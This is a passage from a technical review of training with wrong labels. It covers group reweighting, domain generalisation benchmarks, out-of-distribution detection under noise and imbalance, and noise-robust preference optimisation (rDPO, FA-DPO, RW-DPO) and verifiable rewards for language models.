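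A small set of reliable labels gives a stronger signal. POTER, a method by Jo and colleagues, uses the validation images of the rare groups as a reference. Within each recorded class, it matches the training images to the reference images so that the total squared distance between their pretrained features is as small as possible. Each training image gets a score $f_i$, which measures how much this total would rise if the image counted for more. The image's weight is then proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ.

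A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it looks unlike the reference waterbirds on land. An ordinary waterbird on water also gets a low weight. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Labels flipped | Neighbours, then RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% of all labels | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| 30% of all labels | 68.9% | 85.3% |
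| 60% of labels in rare groups only | 7.5% | 78.3% |

In the last row, most waterbirds on land have the label "landbird", so the recorded labels match the background even more often than before. A vote among neighbours then gives the wrong label, and the problem can be detected only with labels from outside the training set. POTER's reference set provides such labels, but it must cover every rare group. Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when a group is missing.

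Group labels help in a different way, by preventing a method from discarding a whole group as noise. Group DRO's results show that group labels do not identify which of the group's examples are mislabelled.

Knowing who labelled each example can help distinguish wrong labels from rare groups. A careless annotator's labels have high losses across all groups, while a rare group's high losses are spread over many annotators. Li and colleagues simulated ten annotators for the HIV data, seven always right and three labelling at random, and tilted the loss against the unreliable ones. Accuracy on the rare class was 80.6%, compared with 83.4% when every label was correct. Real annotators are harder to tell apart because their mistakes overlap. A specialist who labels only rare cases could also look unreliable.

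If a developer can check only some of the labels, a small set with known groups is probably the best place to start. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to learn weights for the remaining data. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data were wrong, and the method gave almost all mislabelled examples from rare groups weights near zero.

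## Accuracy on shifted data and detection of unfamiliar inputs

New data can differ from a classifier's training data in two ways. Some inputs belong to classes it knows but look different, such as trucks photographed in fog, and the classifier should still label them correctly. Other inputs belong to none of its classes. A network trained on trucks and frogs cannot correctly label a chest X-ray, so the best outcome is for the X-ray to be flagged as unfamiliar. Accuracy on the first kind of input and detection of the second need separate tests, because a method can improve one and leave the other unchanged or worse.

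### ERM on data from a new source

Domain generalisation means training on data from several sources, called domains, and testing on a new source. For example, a developer might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and test on sketches. The simplest approach is to pool all the training domains and use ERM.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared ERM with specialised methods on DomainBed, a suite of image datasets. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) recount in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that carefully tuned ERM beat the best earlier results on average, and that no other algorithm in the comparison beat ERM by more than 1%. Teterwak and colleagues (2025) tuned ERM further and reported that their version, ERM++, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

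In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight specialised methods, and chose all settings using data from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domain. The last column is for a network trained on that domain.

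| Task | ERM | Worst specialised method | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.8% | 59.4% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9% | 67.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 69.1% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 65.6% | 60.0% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment but hardly for motor faults, where the best method gains eight points. The best of eight methods will look good partly by chance, and the ranking changes between tasks. For example, the method that does best on the kitchen task comes last on motor faults. But one method, MOOSA, had a higher average than ERM on all four tasks and with every combination of signals, by 1 to 8 points. It adds training objectives such as predicting one signal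 from another.

Pretraining mattered much more on the task with humans, animals and cartoon figures, where CLIP reached 91.1% without any training on the actions, 20 points above the best specialised method. On the kitchen task it reached only 33.0%, far below ERM. CLIP was pretrained on web images, which presumably include many cartoon animals but few close-ups of hands at a sink.

### When pooling the domains is the wrong objective

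Zhu and colleagues attribute ERM's strong results to the choice of benchmarks. In these benchmarks, a dog is labelled "dog" in both photographs and paintings, so one classifier can be correct in every domain. Pooling data across domains fails under what they call posterior drift, where the correct label for the same input depends on the domain.

Suppose 80% of one group of readers find a sentence offensive and 30% of another group do. If the groups are the same size, the pooled figure is 55%, so the best pooled classifier predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that also receives the group as input predicts "offensive" for the first group and "not offensive" for the second, and is wrong 25% of the time. More data cannot close this gap of 20 percentage points. For two classes, the gap equals the probability that the two classifiers disagree times the average margin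 between the class probabilities, given the group, when they disagree. Here they disagree only on the second group, which is half the cases, and the margin there is 70% minus 30%, so the gap is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The remedy is to keep ERM and add a description of the domain as an input.

Class proportions can also change between domains. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, separate this from changes in appearance:

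$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + \sum_c |\pi_{\text{new}}(c)-\pi_{\text{old}}(c)|\,R_{\text{old}}(c) + L\sum_c \pi_{\text{new}}(c)\,W_c$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{\text{old}}(c)$ is its average loss in the training domains, $W_c$ is the distance between its features in the old and new domains, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the features. Suppose a rare class has an average loss of 0.40, a common one has 0.05, and the rare class grows from 10% to 30% of the data. The overall loss rises from 0.085 to 0.155 even if the features within each class stay the same. The bound in this case is 0.175.

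Yeom and colleagues use the bound to justify a training term that pulls together the features of each class across domains. The justification is weak because their limit on the last sum includes the full diameter of the feature space. No two distributions in that space can be further apart than its diameter, so the limit would hold without any alignment.

### Does label noise give specialised methods an advantage?

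One argument for specialised methods is that wrong labels make ERM more likely to learn a misleading feature. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) develops this argument by comparing two linear classifiers that both fit every training label. One uses the core features and the other uses a shortcut, such as the background. Each has to memorise the examples that its features get wrong, and each memorised example adds roughly a constant $C$ to the squared size of the weights.

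Suppose the shortcut matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped. The core classifier memorises $\eta n$ examples. The shortcut classifier memorises the flipped labels where the shortcut is right and the honest ones where it is wrong, which makes $n[\gamma\eta + (1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]$. The difference is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 99\%$, the counts are:

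| Labels flipped | Core classifier memorises | Shortcut classifier memorises | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 108 | 8 |
| 25% | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 40% | 400 | 402 | 2 |

Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. If the shortcut needs smaller weights than the core features, its only disadvantage is the extra memorisation it requires. Noise reduces that disadvantage, and more data increases it. In simulations with $\gamma = 99\%$, error on the rare groups was close to zero without noise, but it rose much faster than error on the common groups as noise increased.

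Some domain-generalisation methods resist memorisation. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty if rescaling the network's scores would lower the loss in any one domain:

$$\min_\theta \sum_e \left[\hat R_e + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial \hat R_e(w\phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $e$ runs over the domains and $\phi$ is the score for the positive class. For a single positive example, the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by

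$$1 + 2\lambda\,\phi\,(1-p)(\phi p - 1)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. With $\lambda = 100$ and $p = 62\%$, the factor is about −25, so training pushes the score down instead of up. This stops the network from becoming confident about a wrong label, but it holds back correct labels in the same way. The formula also treats one example in isolation. The actual penalty squares an average over the whole domain, where the effects of different examples can cancel.

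In a test on coloured digits, IRM and V-REx, which penalises differences in loss between domains, clearly beat ERM when many labels were wrong. Group DRO performed nearly as well as they did after 5,000 training steps, but with 25% noise it had memorised the errors by step 20,000. IRM and V-REx did not show the same advantage on photographs. The next table gives worst-group accuracy with 10% of labels wrong. Qiao and Low either treated each group as a domain or split the groups across two domains, with more of the rare groups in one.

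| Dataset and domains | ERM, clean labels | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, one domain per group | 86.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Waterbirds, two mixed domains | 81.5% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 63.3% | 66.6% |
| CelebA, one domain per group | 88.1% | 63.1% | 63.0% | 59.3% | 60.2% |
| CelebA, two mixed domains | 71.7% | 65.4% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 69.9% |

ERM loses 6 to 25 points to the noise, and no method reliably recovers them. V-REx leads with mixed domains, but its two-point lead on Waterbirds is small given so few runs. ERM is also a stronger baseline here than usual because it weights every domain equally, which balances the groups in the first and third rows.

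Qiao and Low suggest several reasons for the difference. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, so it memorises less. The shortcut (telling men from women) may be no easier to learn than the core feature (telling blond hair from dark). Their two mixed domains also differed by less than two percentage points in how well the shortcut worked, and IRM relies on such differences. On four datasets with new domains and noisy training labels, the most accurate method was usually Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

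### Moving the inputs or reweighting them

Mixup changes the data, while group DRO changes the weights. Hanselle and colleagues compare such methods within one formula with three design choices:

$$\min_h \; \underset{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(P_{\text{ref}})}{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

The developer chooses a reference distribution $P_{\text{ref}}$, a set $\mathcal{U}$ of permitted deviations from it, and a rule $\Phi$ that takes the worst or the best case in the set.

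| Method | Reference distribution | Permitted deviations | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training data | None | – |
| Mixup | Blended pairs of examples | None | – |
| Label smoothing | Training data with softened labels | None | – |
| Group DRO | Training data | Other group proportions | Worst |
| Wasserstein DRO | Training data | Small movements of the data | Worst |

Optimising for the worst case suits shifts that happen after training. ANTIDOTE lowers the weight of examples with high losses. This optimises for the best case, which suits errors already in the data, such as wrong labels.

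Hanselle and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images with 19 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and pixel noise. Their version of Wasserstein DRO perturbs each training image:

$$\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varrho} \ell\bigl(h(x_i+\delta),y_i\bigr)$$

At each step, the algorithm moves every image a short distance $\varrho$ in the direction that raises its loss, then updates the network. This distance was less than 1% of the typical distance between two training images. All images keep the same weight, whereas loss tilting changes the weights, here in either direction, and leaves the images unchanged. Reweighting a clean training set cannot add kinds of images that it lacks, such as trucks in fog.

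| Method | Error, settings chosen on clean images | Error, settings chosen on other corruptions | ECE, settings chosen on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 25.1% | 0.159 |
| Random noise added to inputs | 25.0% | 22.4% | 0.159 |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 0.107 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 16.7% | 0.116 |
| Loss tilting | 26.0% | 25.3% | 0.142 |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 0.140 |

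Wasserstein DRO clearly performs best on error. Across combinations of methods, adding it reduced error for 15 of the 19 corruptions, but raised error by about six points on images with altered contrast and by almost three points on images with fog. It also makes each epoch take more than three times as long.

The 19.5% error applies only if the developer has already chosen Wasserstein DRO. When Hanselle and colleagues also used clean validation images to choose the method, the error was 24.4%, barely better than ERM, because the method that does best on clean images is not the one that does best on corrupted ones. Choosing the method on images with other kinds of corruption gave an error of 16.7%, so including some realistic corruption in the validation set helped more than most of the methods in the table.

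Combining methods reduced error further, again mainly when validation used other corruptions. The best combination had an error of 14.8% when chosen this way, but 24.0% when chosen on clean images. Adding a fourth or fifth method brought no further gain. According to the paper, validation on other corruptions helped for every held-out group of corruptions, but its own figures show clean validation doing slightly better on the weather and digital groups in one of three runs.

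Combining Mixup with input noise has no advantage over noise alone in a linear model with squared loss. In that model, adding random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs is the same as adding a penalty $\sigma^2\|\beta\|^2$ on the weights $\beta$, while Mixup alone leaves the solution unchanged. Applying Mixup and then noise only strengthens the noise penalty, by a factor of 1.5 if the blending proportion is uniform, so a developer could get the same model by adding more noise without Mixup. Hanselle and colleagues show that Mixup does change the solution with cross-entropy or with a model that is not linear in the input.

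The same comparison was repeated on people's preferences between pairs of answers. A small network was trained on judgements of helpfulness and tested on judgements of harmlessness. Its error was 49.0% with ERM and 49.2% with loss tilting, both close to guessing. It was 40.1% with Wasserstein DRO and 38.8% with random noise added to the inputs.

Validation data mattered even more here. No method improved the validation loss on helpfulness, and the single method selected using helpfulness data had an error of 48.0%. With validation data on harmlessness, the best single method had an error of 38.6% and the best combination 32.1%. Part of this success may come from the features, because the pretrained network that supplied them had already trained on the same preference collection.

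Reweighting groups helped on Waterbirds because the training data contain the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with ERM, 79.7% when all the weight in each batch went to its worst group, and 81.4% when the group weights were updated gradually, as in Sagawa and colleagues' method. About a fifth of batches contain no waterbird on land, and in those batches a method that sets weights from the current batch alone favours the wrong group.

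Training length can distort comparisons of this kind, as a pilot experiment with 25% wrong labels showed. Mixup beat ERM by 1.8 points after 60 epochs and by 7.2 after 180, but by only 1.9 when Hanselle and colleagues chose each method's training length on validation data. Most of the 7.2-point gain came from training ERM for too long.

### Unfamiliar images after training on wrong labels

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs work on an already trained classifier. The simplest flags an image if the classifier's softmax confidence in its prediction is low. Others measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images.

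Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 such detectors on 396 classifiers. They trained three types of network on 22 sets of clean or noisy labels, with three random seeds, and saved each network at its best epoch and at the end of training. The unfamiliar images came from seven datasets, including ones of house numbers, textures and satellite pictures. When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all classifiers and detectors fell by more than five points.

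A closer look at softmax confidence shows where the loss comes from. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues split the familiar test images into those that the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the overall score is an exact mixture of the two:

$$\text{AUROC} = a\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

For softmax confidence, the median of $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 0.5, so it did not separate misclassified images from unfamiliar ones, even with more accurate classifiers. If $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5 and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{right}}$ is 0.95, the overall AUROC is 0.93 at 95% accuracy and 0.77 at 60%. Detection therefore seems to improve with accuracy only because there are fewer mistakes to confuse with unfamiliar images.

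For each set of labels, the table gives each detector's AUROC with the classifier on which it performed best. "Mahalanobis" measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary. "Gram matrices" compares the correlations between an input's features, at several depths of the network, with the range of those correlations in the training data.

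| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Gram matrices | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

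Distance-based detectors probably do better because they depend more on what an image shows and less on the prediction. If half the blurred trucks in the training data are labelled "automobile", the network may give a new blurred truck a probability of 50% for each class. This confidence is low, but the truck's features still resemble those of other vehicles. A picture of a house number can get the same low confidence even though its features are unlike anything in the training set.

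Even so, only four detectors had a median $\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$ of at least 0.6, which is still poor, and nearest neighbours was not among them. The table also overstates how well the Gram matrices perform, because it reports their result with the best network. With two of the three network types, that detector often did worse than chance. With networks pretrained on ImageNet, all 20 detectors still confused the networks' mistakes on bird species and aircraft models with unfamiliar classes.

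Human labelling errors harmed detection of unfamiliar inputs less than uniform label noise at the same rate, although accuracy was similar. Uniform noise lowers the network's confidence on every image, whereas human errors leave it confident on images that people find easy. Robust losses, by contrast, work better with uniform noise than with human errors.

Early stopping helped nearly all the detectors. Clean labels mattered less than one might expect for setting up the detectors. For Mahalanobis distance, class averages from the large noisy training set worked better than those from a small clean set.

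### A robust loss does not repair the features

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) tested the obvious fix, which is to train with a loss that tolerates wrong labels and then use a distance-based detector. They measured the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better. All methods in the table except the one in the first row correct for noise during training.

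| Training method, with nearest-neighbour detection | CIFAR-10, uniform 10% | CIFAR-10, uniform 50% | CIFAR-10N "worst" | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for noise | 33.8% | 49.7% | 32.5% | 43.2% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 20.2% | 39.9% | 35.8% | 68.5% |
| VolMinNet | 16.6% | 34.0% | 37.5% | 56.7% |
| DivideMix | 56.2% | 38.8% | 39.3% | 56.3% |
| NOODLE | 13.3% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 36.5% |

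On uniform noise, the robust loss and the transition matrix both helped a lot. With heavy human labelling errors, all three established methods did worse than no correction. Al Azad and Ibrahim point out that these methods correct the predicted probabilities, while the detector uses the features from which those probabilities are computed. A network can learn to predict the right class from features that still mix the classes.

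The network in the first row learned by pulling together the features of images with the same label, rather than through ordinary cross-entropy. But a related nearest-neighbour detector on a network trained with cross-entropy did about as well on the human labels, at 30.9% and 43.2%.

Their remedy, NOODLE, cleans the features during training. With $K$ classes, well-organised features should lie close to a space of about $K$ dimensions. For each batch, the algorithm estimates the $K$ main directions $Q$ of the features $h_j$, and adds a penalty for whatever those directions leave out:

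$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}} + \lambda\sum_j \bigl\|h_j - QQ^{\top}h_j\bigr\|$$

The first term is a loss that already corrects for noise. The penalty sums the lengths of the residuals without squaring them, which favours a few large residuals over many small ones. As a result, most images fit the class structure, but a few unusual ones can deviate from it.

The improvement is real but smaller than it appears from the false positive rates. On the "worst" labels, AUROC rose from 92.9% without correction to 93.8%. Al Azad and Ibrahim also tried several versions of NOODLE and put the best one in the main comparison. On clean labels, that version's false positive rate was 14.4%, compared with 21.1% for the uncorrected network, so some of the benefit is unrelated to wrong labels.

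### Unequal classes and unfamiliar inputs

Rare classes are a problem for detectors of unfamiliar inputs because the network has seen few examples of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a version of it whose largest class has 100 times as many images as its smallest. One method they tested, outlier exposure, also trains the network on a separate set of unfamiliar images and teaches it to give every class equal probability on those images.

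| Method and training classes | AUROC | False positive rate | Accuracy on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, equal | 85.9% | 52.5% | 93.5% |
| Softmax confidence, unequal | 72.3% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| Outlier exposure, equal | 96.7% | 14.6% | 92.8% |
| Outlier exposure, unequal | 89.9% | 34.8% | 73.3% |
| Outlier exposure with class weights, unequal | 89.3% | 37.1% | 70.4% |
| Outlier exposure with logit adjustment, unequal | 89.5% | 34.9% | 73.9% |
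| Wang and colleagues' method, unequal | 91.0% | 33.4% | 77.1% |

Imbalance lowers the AUROC of softmax confidence by almost 14 points. Not all of that drop is due to the unequal proportions, because the imbalanced set is also smaller. If class sizes fall geometrically from 5,000 to 50, it has only about 12,400 images instead of 50,000. An equally small balanced set would have been a useful control.

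Class weights and logit adjustment did not improve detection, and logit adjustment raised accuracy by less than a point. Both change how the network assigns images to known classes, which does not help detect images that belong to none of them. Wang and colleagues found that the features of rare classes overlapped heavily with those of unfamiliar images, while those of common classes stayed separate. Their method therefore pushes unfamiliar images away from the rare classes only. It cuts the false positive rate by 1.4 points, which leaves most of the loss in detection performance.

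There is a second kind of error. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found that three detectors tended to reject familiar images from rare classes and to accept unfamiliar ones as members of common classes. Bayes' rule accounts for both. If only the class proportions change, moving from the training proportions $\pi_k$ to $K$ equal classes multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by

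$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{P(k \mid x,\ \text{familiar})}{\pi_k}$$

In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set, the largest class has about 40% of the images and the smallest has 0.4%. For an image that clearly resembles the smallest class, $\beta$ is about 25, so a detector that gives it a 20% chance of being familiar should raise that to 86%. For an image that clearly resembles the largest class, $\beta$ is about 0.25, so a 60% chance of being familiar should fall to 27%.

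Liu and colleagues multiply the probability itself by a similar factor. Because the product can exceed 1, they train an extra component to rescale the factor and penalise products above 1. They build the correction into the detector's training loss and report gains on three image benchmarks. As with class weights, the correction is right only if rare classes matter as much as common ones.

Other remedies enrich the rare classes or treat detection as a separate task. Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *EAT*, paste images from rare classes onto unfamiliar backgrounds and add several extra classes for inputs outside the known ones. They note that how well a classifier detects unfamiliar images is not strongly correlated with its accuracy on familiar ones. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) enriches the rare classes because balancing the data by cutting back the common ones can severely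 reduce accuracy. Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, adjust how sharply the network separates its scores for each class, because a single fixed setting made detection unreliable. *MARVEL* (2026), designed for medical images, uses a dedicated part of the network for detection.

Many of these methods train on a collection of unfamiliar images. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps this collection entirely separate from the unfamiliar images used for testing. A developer cannot be sure that the training collection resembles the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive in use.

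Unfamiliar inputs are even harder to detect when the familiar classes have also changed in appearance. Dong and colleagues trained networks on actions by humans and animals, then tested whether they could distinguish cartoon figures performing the same actions from unrelated kitchen videos. All nine methods scored below chance, with AUROCs between 34% and 46%, which means they tended to rate the cartoons as less familiar than the kitchen videos. ERM had the highest score, while MOOSA, which was more accurate than ERM in every comparison, scored 34%.

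## Wrong labels in preference data and reward signals for language models

Language models also learn from labels that can be wrong, such as which of two answers a person preferred, or whether an answer to a maths problem matches a reference answer. Noise corrections designed for image classifiers can be applied almost unchanged to preferences. They suit reference answers poorly, because the model generates its own training examples and a wrong reference answer earns a reward only if the model produces it.

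### From a preference pair to a label

An annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, then chooses one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability of this choice to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It takes the score from the language model itself:

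$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to that copy. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

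The value of $\sigma$ is the model's probability $p$ for the recorded choice, so the loss is $-\log p$, the cross-entropy for two classes. Its gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so a flipped pair, whose label names the worse response, has the most influence once the model has learned the right preference, as with the mislabelled trucks.

### Robust DPO

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, assumes that a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped. Applying the backward correction for two classes gives

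$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)(-\log p)-\varepsilon\,(-\log(1-p))}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Differentiating this changes the gradient weight from $1-p$ to

$$(1-p)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is the weight that Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, state for rDPO. The method is therefore the ordinary binary noise correction applied to pairs.

With $\varepsilon = 20\%$, the correction adds 0.33 to the weight of every pair. Suppose the model gives the truly better response a probability of 90%. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.43, and a flipped pair has a weight of 1.23 in the opposite direction. The average weight towards the better response is $0.8(0.43)-0.2(1.23)$, or 0.10, the same as with clean labels. But a pair's weight never drops below 0.33, however confident the model becomes, and the corrected loss has no lower limit.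 An older variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses label smoothing instead. Its weight is $1-p-\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the response labelled as better, so it stops raising that probability at $1-\varepsilon$.

The correction uses the same flip rate for all pairs. Suppose the developer assumes 20%, but annotators get 2% of easy pairs and 40% of hard pairs wrong. Let $\ell_+$ be the loss for the true preference and $\ell_-$ the loss for its reverse. On easy pairs, the expected corrected loss is $1.3\,\ell_+-0.3\,\ell_-$, which has no lower limit even with unlimited data. On hard pairs, it is $0.67\,\ell_++0.33\,\ell_-$, as if a third of the labels were still wrong.

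Much disagreement between annotators reflects real differences in preference rather than error. *DARC* (2026) notes that annotators disagree systematically. If 40% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, their labels are honest, and a flip rate isn't well defined because there is no single true label.

### Estimating reliability pair by pair

Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, gives each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ and minimises

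$$-\log\bigl((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\bigr)$$

This is forward correction with a different transition matrix for every pair. A small logistic model estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the responses, their predictability under the language model and the gap between their scores. Training alternates between the logistic model and the language model. If the estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, the gradient reverses and training favours the response that the annotator rejected.

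The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model ranked clean test pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Surprisingly, FA-DPO does better with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. In the simulation, a logistic model chose which pairs to flip, and FA-DPO then fitted its own logistic model to response lengths, the same kind of feature. More flips may have made the rule easier to learn. The result shows how well a per-pair correction can work when errors follow a measurable rule, but human errors may not follow one.

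Accuracy on preference pairs is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a model's answers. DPO's accuracy fell almost to chance when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, but its answers still beat those of the model before preference training 64% of the time, compared with 67% without flipped labels.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces GAPO, a method that handles wrong labels without estimating a flip rate. GAPO shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in a batch. It then gives less weight to the pairs whose own gap shrinks most. When flips depended on response length, Dr. DPO, a method based on DRO, did worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above, while GAPO outperformed both. With 20% random flips on a larger model, GAPO's lead over Dr. DPO was only 0.4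 points. An adversary can also choose which labels to flip. Against such attacks, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) drops or down-weights the pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most.

### How many flips can a method find?

It is hard to tell from a single label whether someone flipped it. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove a limit on how accurately a method can detect flips, even if it already knows how people's preferences divide. If 80% of people prefer one response and each label has a 50% chance of being flipped, the method is still wrong about whether a label was flipped a fifth of the time. Finding every flip among 20,000 pairs would require pairs so clear-cut that only roughly one person in 20,000 disagrees with the majority.

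Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight $w_i$ and models the probability of the recorded choice as

$$w_i\,p+(1-w_i)(1-p)$$

This is the FA-DPO formula with $\varepsilon_x = 1-w_i$, but RW-DPO estimates each weight separately instead of predicting it from features. A penalty keeps $w_i$ at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly conflicts with the label. Training starts with plain DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model.

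Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, after flipping some labels at random. A separate reward model compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers are equally good.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
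| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

This test should suit rDPO, because the flips were random and rDPO was given their rate. It still lost ten points when 30% of the labels were flipped, so an unrealistic noise model can't be its only weakness. Its unbounded loss is plausibly another.

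RW-DPO caught 30–31% of the flipped pairs and wrongly flagged 11–13% of the sound ones. At a 10% flip rate, about three quarters of the flagged pairs were sound, and at 30% about half were. Fully reversing every flagged label would have been risky, so Luo and colleagues chose settings that mostly lowered the weights.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO both beat clean-label DPO even when no labels had been flipped, so their high win rates probably don't come from detecting flipped labels. PLC-DPO, which mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, corrected flipped and unflipped pairs equally and did just as well. UltraFeedback may already contain wrong labels, or both methods may limit overconfidence in a way that helps whether or not the labels are right. Plain label smoothing doesn't have this benefit, since cDPO, which uses it, did worse than DPO at every flip rate.

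### Reference answers as labels

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the annotator's choice with an automatic check. The model writes several responses to a question, and a program compares each final answer with a reference answer or runs the response against tests. Each response gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, converts these into advantages:

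$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If the reference answer is wrong, every correct response gets a reward of 0, and a response gets 1 only if it contains the same wrong answer. If one of 16 responses does, its advantage is 3.9 and the advantage of each of the others is −0.26. If none does, all rewards are equal and the question has no effect on training. The harm therefore depends on how often the model would make that mistake.

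Transition matrices do not suit this setting. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a matrix needs a fixed list of classes, but wrong answers form an open set.

### Does this training tolerate wrong answers?

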